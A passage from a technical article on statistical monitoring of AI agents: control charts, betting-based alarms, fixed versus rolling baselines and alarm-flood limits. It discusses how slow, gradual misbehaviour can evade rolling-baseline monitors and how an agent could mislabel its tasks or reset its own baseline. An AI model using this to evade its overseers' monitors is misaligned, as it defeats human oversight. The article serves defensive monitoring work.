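| 6 | 407 | 416.7 | 69 |
| 7 | 419 | 417.3 | 78 |
| 8 | 433 | 421.2 | 101 |
| 9 | 441 | 426.2 | 132 |

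The CUSUM raises an alarm in hour 8 and the EWMA in hour 9. The Shewhart chart does not raise one, because no reading comes near 460.

One nine-hour run is weak evidence, but average run lengths show the same pattern. The table lists these averages in hours, taken from published tables for the EWMA chart and SAS's CUSUM pages. The Shewhart figures also come from the EWMA tables, because an EWMA chart with r = 1 is a Shewhart chart.

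| True average | Shewhart, k = 3 | EWMA, r = 0.25, k = 3 | Two-sided CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (no change) | 370 | 503 | 465 |
| 410 | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| 420 | 44 | 11 | 10 |
| 440 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 460 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 480 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a rise to 420 four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for jumps of three standard deviations or more, which is a reason to run it alongside one of the others. The online textbook chapter *Process monitoring in context* places the EWMA between the two because adjusting its weight can make it behave like either one.

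JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the CUSUM for gradual drift too. If the agent makes one more request each hour than in the hour before, and the readings have no scatter, the CUSUM raises an alarm after 24 hours, the EWMA after 26 and the Shewhart chart after 61. With ordinary scatter, the Shewhart alarm would usually come sooner. These times assume that new readings are compared with a fixed average of 400. A baseline recalculated every night would partly follow the rise.

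### What the optimality theorem promises

Among all alarm rules whose average run length without a change is at least some chosen value, none has a smaller worst-case average detection delay than the CUSUM. The worst case covers every time at which the change might happen and every history that might precede it. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, traces this guarantee to Lorden, who set out the criterion in 1971, and Moustakides, who proved the exact result in 1986.

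The CUSUM in the theorem adds up log-likelihood ratios. Each one measures how much more probable a reading is under the changed distribution than under the normal one. For a normal distribution whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the ratio is

log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) = δ × ( z − δ/2 )

With δ = 1 this is z − 0.5, so the reference value of 0.5 makes the upper sum optimal for detecting a rise of exactly one standard deviation.

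The theorem assumes independent readings and requires the operator to specify the distributions before and after the change. Ramdas notes that much of the classical theory also requires both distributions. The reference value, k, affects both false alarms and detection speed. According to SAS, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 1 and h = 3 has a false alarm every 981 readings, less than half as often as the chart in the example. It still detects a rise of two standard deviations faster, in 3.75 readings instead of 4.01, but takes 17 readings instead of 10 to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

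An operator can estimate an agent's normal behavior, but nobody can specify how the agent will behave once it starts to slip out of control. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use a CUSUM tuned to detect the smallest change that matters, but the detection delay it predicts may not hold.

### Where agent data depart from the assumptions

Agents work in bursts. Suppose an agent never makes fewer than 380 requests an hour, and the excess over 380 is usually small but occasionally large, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. Hourly requests again have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20, so a Shewhart chart has the same limits. But 1.8% of hours now exceed the upper limit of 460, so false alarms come every 55 hours instead of every 370.

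The remedy is to use an empirical quantile, which doesn't assume any particular curve. The operator sorts past readings and sets the limit at a value that only a chosen share of them exceeded. For one false alarm in 370 hours, the limit for this agent is about 498. This method needs a long history. Sixty days contain 1,440 hours, and only about four of them should have readings above that limit, so the estimate depends on very little data. The 99th percentile in Sharif's profile is easier to estimate, but using it as the limit gives a false alarm every 100 readings.

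Daily cycles cause the opposite problem. An agent that makes 600 requests an hour by day and 200 by night also averages 400, but its standard deviation is about 200. Three-sigma limits then run from below zero to 1,000, so nighttime activity could triple without triggering an alarm. Sharif's profile includes the hour of the day and the day of the week for this reason. A separate baseline for each of the week's 168 hours would have only eight or nine readings after sixty days, so it makes sense to group similar hours, such as weekday nights.

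Changing tasks widen the limits in the same way, and a separate baseline for each type of task narrows them again. The system that assigns the work should supply the task label, because if the agent supplied it, a wrong label could cause its readings to be compared with a more permissive baseline. Dividing activity counts by the amount of work also helps. An agent that usually makes eight requests per price list will make more requests when it has more lists to fetch, but its requests per list should stay about the same.

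High readings also tend to follow one another, because an agent that starts a long download at two o'clock is probably still busy with it at three. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further hour, the standard deviation of the EWMA in the example is about 1.5 times what the formula predicts. Its three-sigma limits are then effectively two-sigma limits, with 4% of readings outside them instead of 0.3%. The operator can widen the limits to 366 and 434, or predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors, which should be closer to independent.

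Monitors can also make their own readings dependent on one another. If a monitor calculates "requests in the last hour" every minute, consecutive readings share 59 of their 60 minutes. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such overlap in simulated forecasts in which nothing had changed. Its alarm rule should have gone off in no more than 3 of 60 runs on average. It went off in 2 or 3 when each forecast had its own data, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 data points. Using only forecasts that did not overlap restored the limit on false alarms, provided that the forecaster's settings were correct and fixed. The paper studied forecasting models, not AI agents, but overlap works the same way in a count of requests. Avoiding overlap can delay an alarm, since a monitor with one reading an hour may have to wait up to an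 hour for the next one.

### Agents without a history

A new agent has no baseline, and estimates from its first few hours are unreliable. The main remedy is to borrow a baseline from similar agents. Sharif calls these agents a peer group and requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members. Sharif also lets an agent keep its recorded history when it moves to a new host.

The calculation needs two standard deviations. One is the hour-to-hour variation within an agent, σ. The other, τ (tau), measures how much the long-run averages of different agents vary. If similar agents average μ requests an hour, and the new agent has averaged x̄ over its first n hours, then for normally distributed, independent readings

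estimated mean = ( μ/τ² + n × x̄/σ² ) / ( 1/τ² + n/σ² )

standard deviation for the next reading = √( σ² + 1 / ( 1/τ² + n/σ² ) )

Suppose similar agents average 380 with τ = 40, and σ is 20. Before the new agent has done anything, its standard deviation is 45 and its three-sigma limits are 246 and 514. After four hours with an average of 400, the estimated mean is 399 and the limits are about 332 and 465, close to the 340 and 460 of an agent with a long history. For this quantity and this kind of task, pooling therefore matters most in the first few hours. Pooling helps for much longer with rare events, because a single agent may need months to produce enough refused permissions for a baseline, while fifty similar agents could produce them in days.

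It also helps to wait before switching on the alarms. In one simulation by Han and colleagues, the monitor was still estimating the normal spread of the data when its alarms were switched on after 500 steps. It raised between 33 and 42 alarms in each of 60 runs, although the process generating the data had not changed. With a warm-up of 2,000 or 5,000 steps, it raised none. During the warm-up, the agent needs limits that do not depend on history, such as a list of permitted destinations.

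### The history as one dependent process

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats dependence between interactions as normal. Xie represents each completed interaction as a triple X(t) = (P(t), R(t), U(t)), where P is the prompt or context, R is the model's response, and U is the feedback from a user, a tool or the environment. The probabilities of the next response depend on the current context and the entire history before it, and earlier responses help determine later contexts.

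A monitor reduces this history to a score Z(t) for each interaction. The alarm goes off at the first time t when

W( Z(1), …, Z(t) ) > b

where W is a statistic calculated from all the scores so far and b is the alarm limit. All three charts fit this form. For the Shewhart chart, W is the distance of the latest reading from the mean in standard deviations, and b is 3. For the CUSUM, W is the larger of the two sums and b is 5.

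The framework adds a different definition of change. Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given the past, since the change may not show in the overall distribution. Suppose an agent makes 400 requests an hour and meets 20 refusals a week. It normally tries again after one or two of the refusals and stops after the rest. If it begins to try again after ten of them, and does correspondingly less of something else, the number of requests and the number of refusals stay the same, but a score that records only what follows a refusal would change sharply.

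Xie recommends basing such scores on the observable history, with a model's internal workings as an optional refinement. That suits an out-of-band monitor, although a gateway can supply only part of the triple. The article is a discussion piece about systems built on language models and contains no measurements of agents, so each operator would have to estimate how strongly an agent's actions depend on its earlier ones.

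### Betting against the baseline

Alarm rules based on betting are another way to handle dependence. They also control the overall risk of a false alarm, which grows each time an ordinary test is repeated. An operator who runs an ordinary test every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent hours. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value α, however long they run and however often someone checks them.

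The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets it against the baseline at each step. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that the stake cannot grow on average if the baseline is correct. Ville's inequality (1939) then guarantees that, under a correct baseline, the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20.

In the example of refused permissions, past records suggest that the agent tries again after about 6% of refusals, and the operator allows for up to 10%. After each refusal, the monitor multiplies its stake by 4 if the agent tries again and by 2/3 if it stops. The bet is fair because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1 at a rate of 10%, and less than 1 at lower rates. If the agent stops after the second refusal but tries again after the first, third and fourth, a starting stake of 1 goes to 4, 2.7,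 10.7 and 42.7, and the alarm goes off at the fourth refusal.

This calculation does not require refusals to be independent. The chance of another attempt may depend on anything in the agent's history, as long as it never exceeds 10%. The allowance matters because, as Kurečka and colleagues point out, a model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong. Testing an exact baseline would tell the operator nothing new, so they test a range. A harmless episode can still break the limit. For example, the stake will grow if someone sets a permission wrongly and the agent sensibly keeps trying all afternoon.

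A long quiet period weakens the bet. After ten refusals with a single further attempt, the stake has fallen to about 0.1 and has to grow 200-fold before it reaches 20. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a standard solution, which is to start a new bet of 1 at every step and add up all the stakes:

M(t) = ( 1 + M(t−1) ) × payoff(t), starting from M(0) = 0

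If the agent stops after every refusal for a long time, M settles near 2 instead of falling towards zero. The same four refusals then take M to 12, 8.7, 38.7 and 158.7, and the last value exceeds an alarm limit of 100.

The guarantee also changes, in that the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, but with a limit of b the average wait before one (the average run length) is at least b readings. Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t readings is also at most t/b. With b = 100, the chance is at most 10% over the first ten refusals. This bound rules out a monitor whose average is long only because a few very long waits offset many early false alarms.

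Kurečka and colleagues tested their design on 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, and it detected mismatches between model and environment faster than existing monitors. The design needs a finite list of possible states and actions and a model of how likely each next state is. Both are easy to provide for categories such as "stopped" and "tried again", but nobody has such a model for everything an agent might write.

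Zhou and colleagues developed a monitor for text and images, where the operator may not know what to measure. It learns from past observations what might be changing, bets that the next observation will show that change, and compares the result with a calibration set of normal examples. Thirty examples were enough to control false alarms in nearly all their tests, though the mathematical guarantee holds only as the set's size approaches infinity. The learned monitors detected changes in restaurant reviews and in drafts of clinical notes faster than monitors with a fixed measure. When the monitor uses a language model to label the data, an unannounced update to that model can break the guarantee, so operators need to keep its version fixed.

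They also assume independent observations, the assumption Xie considers hard to justify. The alarm rule that failed in 58 or 59 of 60 runs for Han and colleagues was itself a betting rule. It ranked each new score among the earlier ones, and its guarantee required that the order of the scores carry no information. The label "valid at any time" therefore doesn't guarantee that a test's baseline assumptions hold for a particular agent. Before relying on the alarms, an operator can check these assumptions by replaying several stretches of ordinary history through the monitor and counting how often it goes off.

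## Should the baseline move with the agent or stay fixed?

An alarm limit depends on the period of past readings used to set it, and the operator has to decide whether that period stays fixed or moves forward with time. Agents change for legitimate reasons, such as adding to their memory, taking on new work, and receiving new models and instructions. A fixed baseline treats these changes as deviations, so it raises false alarms. A rolling baseline adjusts to them, but it also adjusts to gradual misbehaviour, because the readings don't show why the agent's behaviour changed.

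Both moving and fixed baselines are in use. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 business workflows and compared each workflow's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions. That sample is so small that the standard deviation estimated from it would typically be off by about 16%, even if the readings were independent and normally distributed. An agent's first interactions may also be untypical, since its memory is still nearly empty.

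AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends rolling baselines because a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous." It advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data and then keep updating the baseline, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS also expects this method to detect gradual shifts, such as a slow rise in how often an agent passes cases to a person, but a short calculation shows why that is doubtful.

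### A growing workload

The agent that averages 400 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, has an upper three-sigma limit of 460. Suppose its firm gradually gives it more work, so its average rises by 0.2 requests, or 0.01 standard deviations, every hour.

With a fixed baseline, the average reaches the limit at hour 300. Ordinary variation between readings usually sets off the first alarm much earlier, and does so within four days half the time. By hour 800 the average is 560, eight standard deviations above where it started, and almost every reading sets off an alarm even though nothing is wrong.

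Now let the baseline be the latest 200 readings. Their average age is about 100 hours, so the rolling mean is always about 100 hours behind:

gap = rise per reading × (window length + 1) / 2 = 0.01 × 201 / 2 ≈ 1 standard deviation

The gap stays at 20 requests for as long as the rise continues.

| Hour | Average requests | Fixed limit | Rolling mean | Rolling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 460 | 400 | 460 |
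| 300 | 460 | 460 | 440 | 509 |
| 550 | 510 | 460 | 490 | 559 |
| 800 | 560 | 460 | 540 | 609 |

The rolling limit is 69 requests above the rolling mean instead of 60, because the rise within the window adds to the measured scatter. A longer window does not solve this. Once a steady rise fills the window, the current average can never be more than √3, or about 1.7, measured standard deviations above the rolling mean, however steep the rise. It helps to estimate the scatter from the differences between consecutive readings, which a slow trend hardly affects. (If neighbouring hours are correlated, those differences are too small and need a correction.)

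With the rise, the rolling chart raises an alarm about every 140 hours instead of every 370, which adds a few alarms a month that a busy operator could easily dismiss. A CUSUM on the same rolling baseline does better. It adds up the constant gap of one standard deviation and would usually raise an alarm within the first hundred hours. But the gap shrinks in proportion to the rate of change, so the CUSUM would also miss a slow enough rise.

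The table shows that a steady rise will eventually cross a limit calculated from a fixed reference period. AWS lists reliance on static thresholds as a mistake because gradual drift may never cross one, but this can be true of a threshold that someone has set by hand far above normal activity.

Some evidence favours baselines that adapt. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites work by Shukla (2025) in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected goal drift, safety violations, trust shocks and cost spikes faster than static thresholds did. Shocks and spikes are sudden, and a rolling baseline detects sudden changes well. The speed advantage does not show how much slow movement the baseline would absorb.

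### Five agents that learn from one another

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on agents whose work required them to change. Each of the five agents consisted of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a memory of questions and answers. Forty of the fifty questions had permanent answers. Each of the other ten, like a question about today's weather, had a 4% chance of getting a new answer at every step.

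At the start, each agent held the answers to ten questions of its own. It could learn the rest only from the others, so at each step it picked another agent and asked it five questions, favouring those it had not asked recently. Agents that gave no preference to recent memories soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, the level expected from guessing. Agents that favoured recent memories stayed much more accurate, so in this system an agent had to depart from its starting behaviour to do its job properly.

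To measure behaviour, Helm and colleagues put the same questions to every agent and converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The distance between two agents, or between one agent at two times, is

D = (1/M) × √( sum over the M questions of the squared distance between the two answer vectors )

From these distances they calculated how much the whole group differed between any two steps, then placed the steps along a line so that the spacing matched those differences as closely as possible. They plotted each step's position, a single number, on a Shewhart chart. The monitor is in-band in this form because it relies on the agents' own answers, but the argument about baselines would be the same for a count from a gateway.

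The fixed chart took its limits from steps 100 to 300, while the rolling chart used the latest 200 steps. No agent misbehaved, but after step 300 the number drifted down and repeatedly fell below the fixed chart's lower limit. These were all false alarms, caused by agents learning what they were supposed to learn. The same readings mostly stayed within the rolling chart's limits. The comparison is only an illustration from one system's history, and it doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the fixed chart.

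They then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of real answers. The rolling chart clearly detected this change when it was abrupt but largely missed it when it was gradual. The gradual change did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

### What the theorem establishes

A rolling chart judges the latest reading only by its distance from the window's mean, and that distance does not change if every reading rises by the same amount. Once 200 steps have passed after a permanent jump, a 200-reading window contains only readings at the new level, and the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. An operator who ignores the early alarms will therefore see them stop even though nobody has fixed the problem.

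Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough misbehaving agents could gradually shift the group's behaviour by a set amount, up to a ceiling that depends on the system, while the chance of an alarm stayed arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. This holds for any window length and alarm limit. A fixed reference is the natural defence because it measures the whole shift rather than the part that falls within one window.

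They call the combination of this failure and its opposite a learning-security tradeoff. The rolling chart adapts to legitimate change but misses slow misbehaviour, while the fixed chart detects harmful drift but raises false alarms at legitimate change. The proof covers both failures, but it does not and could not show that a fixed chart detects every harmful change, because harm can leave the measured quantity unchanged, as the leak of the customer list did.

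Helm and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect harmful drift against all adversaries. They also conjecture that for any particular pattern of slow misbehaviour, some monitor would detect it. If both conjectures are right, operators would do better to run several different monitors than to search for one that always works.

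The theorem assumes that normal readings are independent and keep the same distribution, but rolling baselines are used because normal readings drift. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation violates this assumption, and that they assumed rather than derived the link between misbehaviour and the measured number. The core argument still holds, because the effect of adding a constant to every reading is simple arithmetic, but the precise guarantee about alarm rates is less certain.

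The experiments are also less realistic than the word "agents" suggests. The agents looked up answers in a small database, all used the same model, and could all talk to one another. To repeat each condition 100 times, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple rule that mostly returned the stored answer, or "I don't know" if there was none. They checked that the two versions behaved similarly. Larger simulations, with up to 100,000 agents, used the same kind of rule, and several comparisons of alarm rates in these simulations are based on four or fewer alarms.

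Helm and colleagues calculated the positions from the complete history, so the reading for step 400 partly depended on what happened afterwards. A live monitor has no later data, so even a rolling chart would need to fix its coordinates using an early reference period. An agent that misbehaved during that period would distort every later measurement.

### Monitors that know what is authorised

The theorem covers monitors that have only the readings, but an operator usually knows more. Suppose the agent with the growing workload makes eight requests for each price list, so its 400 requests correspond to 50 lists and its 560 requests to 70. If the system that assigns the work shows that the firm now assigns 70 lists, the ratio is still eight requests per list, and a fixed baseline for that ratio raises no alarm. If the firm still assigns 50 lists, the ratio has risen to 11.2. The request counts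 are the same in both cases, so a monitor with only those counts could not tell them apart.

Whether the conjecture extends to such monitors is open. Helm and colleagues expect the tradeoff to persist for monitors with richer data, such as tool calls, reasoning and changes to memory, but they leave the question unanswered. Those are all data about the agent, whereas authorisation records describe the operator's decisions, and a slow change in the agent does not alter them as long as the agent cannot write to them. Knowing what was authorised therefore seems likely to remove part of the dilemma. The dilemma remains for changes that nobody decided on, such as a quicker route to a price list that the agent found for itself, or a habit of retrying after refusals.

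A list of permissions is not enough to settle these cases. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proves that a monitor which checks actions one at a time against fixed rules cannot determine whether the overall pattern still matches what the operator authorised. In one simulation of 300 steps, reading and querying fell from 72% of an agent's actions in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, while writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. The agent had permission for every action, so the rules raised no alarm.

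Fernandez proposes a second monitor that compares the mix of actions, their riskiness and the depth of delegation with a reference that is fixed at authorisation and never updated. Across four kinds of test, it detected drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began. But the deviation score can rise only modestly. In the simulation above, it rose from 0.15 in the early steps to 0.22. The reference also came from fifty steps of observed behaviour, so in practice "authorised" meant "what the agent did at first". It is therefore a fixed baseline, and would raise the same false alarms when an agent learns.

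An operator could instead state in advance how behaviour should change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests comparing an agent both with its measured baseline and with declared expectations of how its behaviour will develop. For example, a manager who adds a hundred suppliers could record how many more domains the agent should contact, and the monitor would check the count against that figure. The manager has to declare these expectations, because an agent that declared its own could use them to excuse its drift.

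### Running both baselines

The simplest answer to the dilemma is to keep both baselines and compare their alarms.

| Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |
| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden change within the range of the reference period |
| Alarm | No alarm | Gradual movement, or an old jump that the rolling baseline has absorbed |
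| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change beyond the range of the reference period |

The third combination is the valuable one because either monitor alone would mislead. The rolling chart suggests that nothing is wrong, and the fixed chart doesn't show whether the change happened last night or over three months. Together they show that behaviour has moved a long way without a recent jump, so someone can look for the reason.

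Quantities that follow the workload, such as requests and spending, have the most need of both baselines.

Using a fixed and a moving baseline together cannot establish whether a gradual change is legitimate, and the pair stops being informative if nobody responds to the alarms. In the workload example, the fixed chart is in permanent alarm by hour 800, so it would not show further misbehaviour. The operator needs a way to move the fixed baseline, and the rules for moving it determine how much protection is left.

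### Limiting total movement

One such rule lets the rolling baseline follow the agent, but only within a set distance of a reference that a person has approved. If the approved mean is 400 requests and the allowance is 40, the rolling mean in the workload example reaches 440 at about hour 300 and stops there. The limits then stay fixed until someone has reviewed the change. The agent's behaviour can still move within the allowance without a review, so the allowance should reflect how much unnoticed change the firm could tolerate.

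*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses two thresholds, with a soft flag for moderate drift and a hard flag for severe drift. In its simulation, ten ordinary agents drifted to between 0.6 and 0.9 times the threshold, and seven agents with artificial drift reached 3.3 to 8.3 times. The method classified all seventeen correctly, but no agent received a soft flag, so the simulation did not test the borderline cases that flag is meant for. The result also depended on calibration, since a different way of estimating normal variation would have given three of the ordinary agents soft flags.

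A limit on movement works only if its reference point does not drift. Medical statisticians have studied this problem as bio-creep, in which successive drugs gradually become less effective because each is tested only against the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. Each proposed version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on another, with the measures swapping roles each time, so both fell by 1.25 points every two versions. A policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version let accuracy fall well below its starting level.

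Comparing each proposal with the original version alone also worked poorly when proposals first improved and then fluctuated. The software lost much of what it had gained, and the policy performed about as badly as approving everything. The policies that controlled the decline compared each proposal with all earlier approved versions. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy, where higher is better. A higher number of requests is neither better nor worse, so the equivalent rule for a monitor is that a new baseline must lie within the permitted distance of every earlier approved baseline. A firm can still decide to go beyond that distance, but it has to do so openly and give a reason.

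These protections weaken when the environment changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods against bio-creep control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. The distribution of a deployed agent's tasks usually changes over time.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a formula for how far a chain of references can move. The setting is an agent that proposes changes to its own prompts, memory or tools, and a score Q between 0 and 1 for some ability that the changes must not damage. A new reference may replace the old one only after a "bridge test" on fresh data shows that it loses no more than a tolerance ρ. If the current version may in turn fall short of the latest reference by at most ε, then after K replacements

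Q(current) − Q(original) ≥ −( ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K )

With ε = 0.03 and ρ = 0.02, the total loss after five replacements is at most 0.13. After fifty it is at most 1.03, which gives no protection on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator therefore has to set a limit on the total loss in advance and stop replacing references when it is reached. The terms can be added only if every test uses the same measure and the same kind of tasks.

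Approving changes carefully takes a lot of data. Lonkar ran a statistical simulation, without any real agent, in which each measure had one sample for testing changes and another for checking the evaluator that scored them. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the procedure accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial changes, and it needed 20,000 in each to accept them all. But when the evaluator strongly overrated the changes, a rule without the evaluator check accepted a harmful one in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the full procedure never did.

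### After a new model or prompt

A new model or prompt can change an agent's behaviour within minutes, and the operator knows exactly when the update happened. The old baseline then describes a different agent. A rolling baseline would mix data from both versions until a full window had passed, and an automatic reset would treat whatever the new version does as normal. Lonkar insists that a change of reference is not an administrative reset. If it were, each update would erase the record of earlier drift.

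The alternative is to re-approve the baseline:

1. The deployment system records the change and its time. The agent must not be able to write to this record, or it could trigger a reset itself.
2. The operator stores the old baseline with the version of the model, prompt and tools it belongs to.
3. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same tasks in a test environment and inspects the differences.
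4. The new version starts work under the same temporary limits as an agent without a history, while the monitor collects new readings.
5. A person compares the new baseline with the earlier approved ones and either approves it or withdraws the update.

For the third step, *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much two versions differ:

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

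An outcome here is a category such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. If a firm replays 500 stored requests and 15 end differently, D is 3%, and the firm has those 15 cases to read. The difference may be an improvement. *RADE* recommends a permanent set of requests for comparison over time and a fresh set to reveal problems that the old requests do not cover. D cannot detect a change in an answer's content if its category stays the same. An agent that still fetches the price list but now sends it somewhere else would score zero, so the operator also has to compare destinations.

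Repeated test runs can also provide a provisional baseline before the new version has any history. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes running an agent many times on the same class of scenario to measure its normal variation. The resulting baseline is only as representative as the scenarios used.

An agent with a memory changes a little every day, without a version number for each change. For compliance, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests taking snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, and monitoring its behaviour against the baseline from the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment. This matters because the Act treats some unplanned changes as a "substantial modification",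 and a provider with only a rolling baseline might not notice that its agent had changed that much. The Act itself does not prescribe a particular kind of baseline.

AWS likewise advises operators to plot anomalies alongside model and configuration changes. If a jump in anomalies coincides with an update, the update is an obvious possible cause, although the agent could have started to misbehave on the same day for another reason.

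### Periods that nobody has reviewed

A rolling baseline is safer if suspect readings stay out of it. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (Ardic and Koyuncu, 2026) simulates radio receivers that learn a baseline of normal background levels and raise an alarm at unauthorised transmissions. When one transmitter stayed on for 800 readings, a receiver that included every reading in its baseline stopped raising the alarm after roughly 150, because the transmission had become part of the baseline.

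A second receiver stopped updating its estimate of the background whenever its readings looked suspicious, and its alarm stayed on throughout the transmission. But the true background kept drifting, so the estimate was out of date when the transmission ended, and the receiver needed about 306 readings to recover. A third receiver kept adjusting its estimate at the previous rate of drift and recovered in about 50 readings.

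None of the three handled a gradual increase. It stayed below the exclusion threshold in every run, so all the receivers learned it as normal. The version that projected the drift forward even overshot, because it had also learned the false trend. Ardic and Koyuncu conclude that a monitor has to protect its estimates of both the level and the rate of change. The tests used simulated radio receivers, not AI agents, but any filter that excludes only unusual readings has the same weakness, because a change can be gradual enough to stay below its threshold.

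The rule should therefore depend on review as well as alarms. Recent readings would stay out of the baseline until someone had checked the period they came from. This delay helps even before the review. If the baseline excludes the latest 200 readings and uses the 200 before them, the gap in the workload example grows from one standard deviation to three, and about a third of readings exceed the limit instead of fewer than one in a hundred. The delay also causes more false alarms when workload growth is legitimate.

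A slow rise looks harmless on a chart, so the reviewer also has to check a sample of the period's activity against assigned work, permissions and approved changes. Readings that turn out to be false alarms should go back into the baseline. If the operator permanently discarded every reading more than two standard deviations from the mean, the measured standard deviation of normally distributed readings would shrink by 12%. The next limits would then be narrower and exclude more ordinary behaviour.

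## How many alarms will there be, and what should each one trigger?

Most alarms about AI agents will be false, even if the monitor is accurate, because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a firm's agents complete a million sessions, where a session is one agent's work on one task, and the agents misbehave in ten of them. The monitor flags 95% of the bad sessions and 0.1% of the good ones. It raises nine or ten true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true.

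### Rare misbehaviour and accurate monitors

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

share = p × d / ( p × d + (1 − p) × f )

Here p is the proportion of sessions that are bad, d is the proportion of bad sessions the monitor flags, and f is the proportion of good sessions it flags. In the example, 0.94% of alarms are real. Catching every bad session would raise that share only to 0.99%, while cutting f tenfold would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag at most about one in 105,000 good sessions.

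*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer intrusions. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. The paper imagines a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Suppose a detector flags all twenty of those records. If it also flags one in every 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms will be real, but if it flags one in every 1,000, only about 2% will be.

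Axelsson worried most about the person who answers the alarms. From studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships, he concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such an experiment on intrusion detection, so the figure of half is his judgement.

The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the example, 99.99995% of sessions without an alarm are good, but so are 99.999% of all sessions.

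The figure of ten bad sessions in a million is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for deployed agents. The calculation also treats each session separately, although an agent that misbehaves for weeks gives a monitor many chances to detect it. Axelsson concedes that a similar assumption, that an attack affects only one small group of records, fits anomaly detection less well.

### From one quantity to twenty

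A monitor that continuously charts many quantities will raise many false alarms. A three-sigma chart raises a false alarm about once every 370 readings on average (its average run length), so a monitor that checks one quantity every minute raises about four a day. With 20 independent quantities it raises about 78 a day, and a firm monitoring 50 agents this way would get about 3,900.

Quantities such as requests, spending and traffic tend to rise together, so false alarms come in bursts, although their average number is still 78.

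The operator could widen the limits. Setting them about 4.1 standard deviations from the mean would reduce false alarms to one a day across all 20 quantities. A jump of three standard deviations would then take eight minutes to detect on average instead of two, which many firms could accept, but a rise of one standard deviation would take about 20 hours instead of 44 minutes. This reduction in false alarms also depends on the quantities following a bell curve. For an agent whose activity comes in exponential bursts, the same change would remove only about two-thirds of the false alarms.

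### What one person can handle

Process plants have dealt with the problem of too many alarms for decades. Two widely used guides are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, published by an association of equipment users. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 is *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from earlier editions of both guides.

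| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target average alarm rate gives an operator about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because an operator who gets mostly urgent alarms cannot tell which to answer first.

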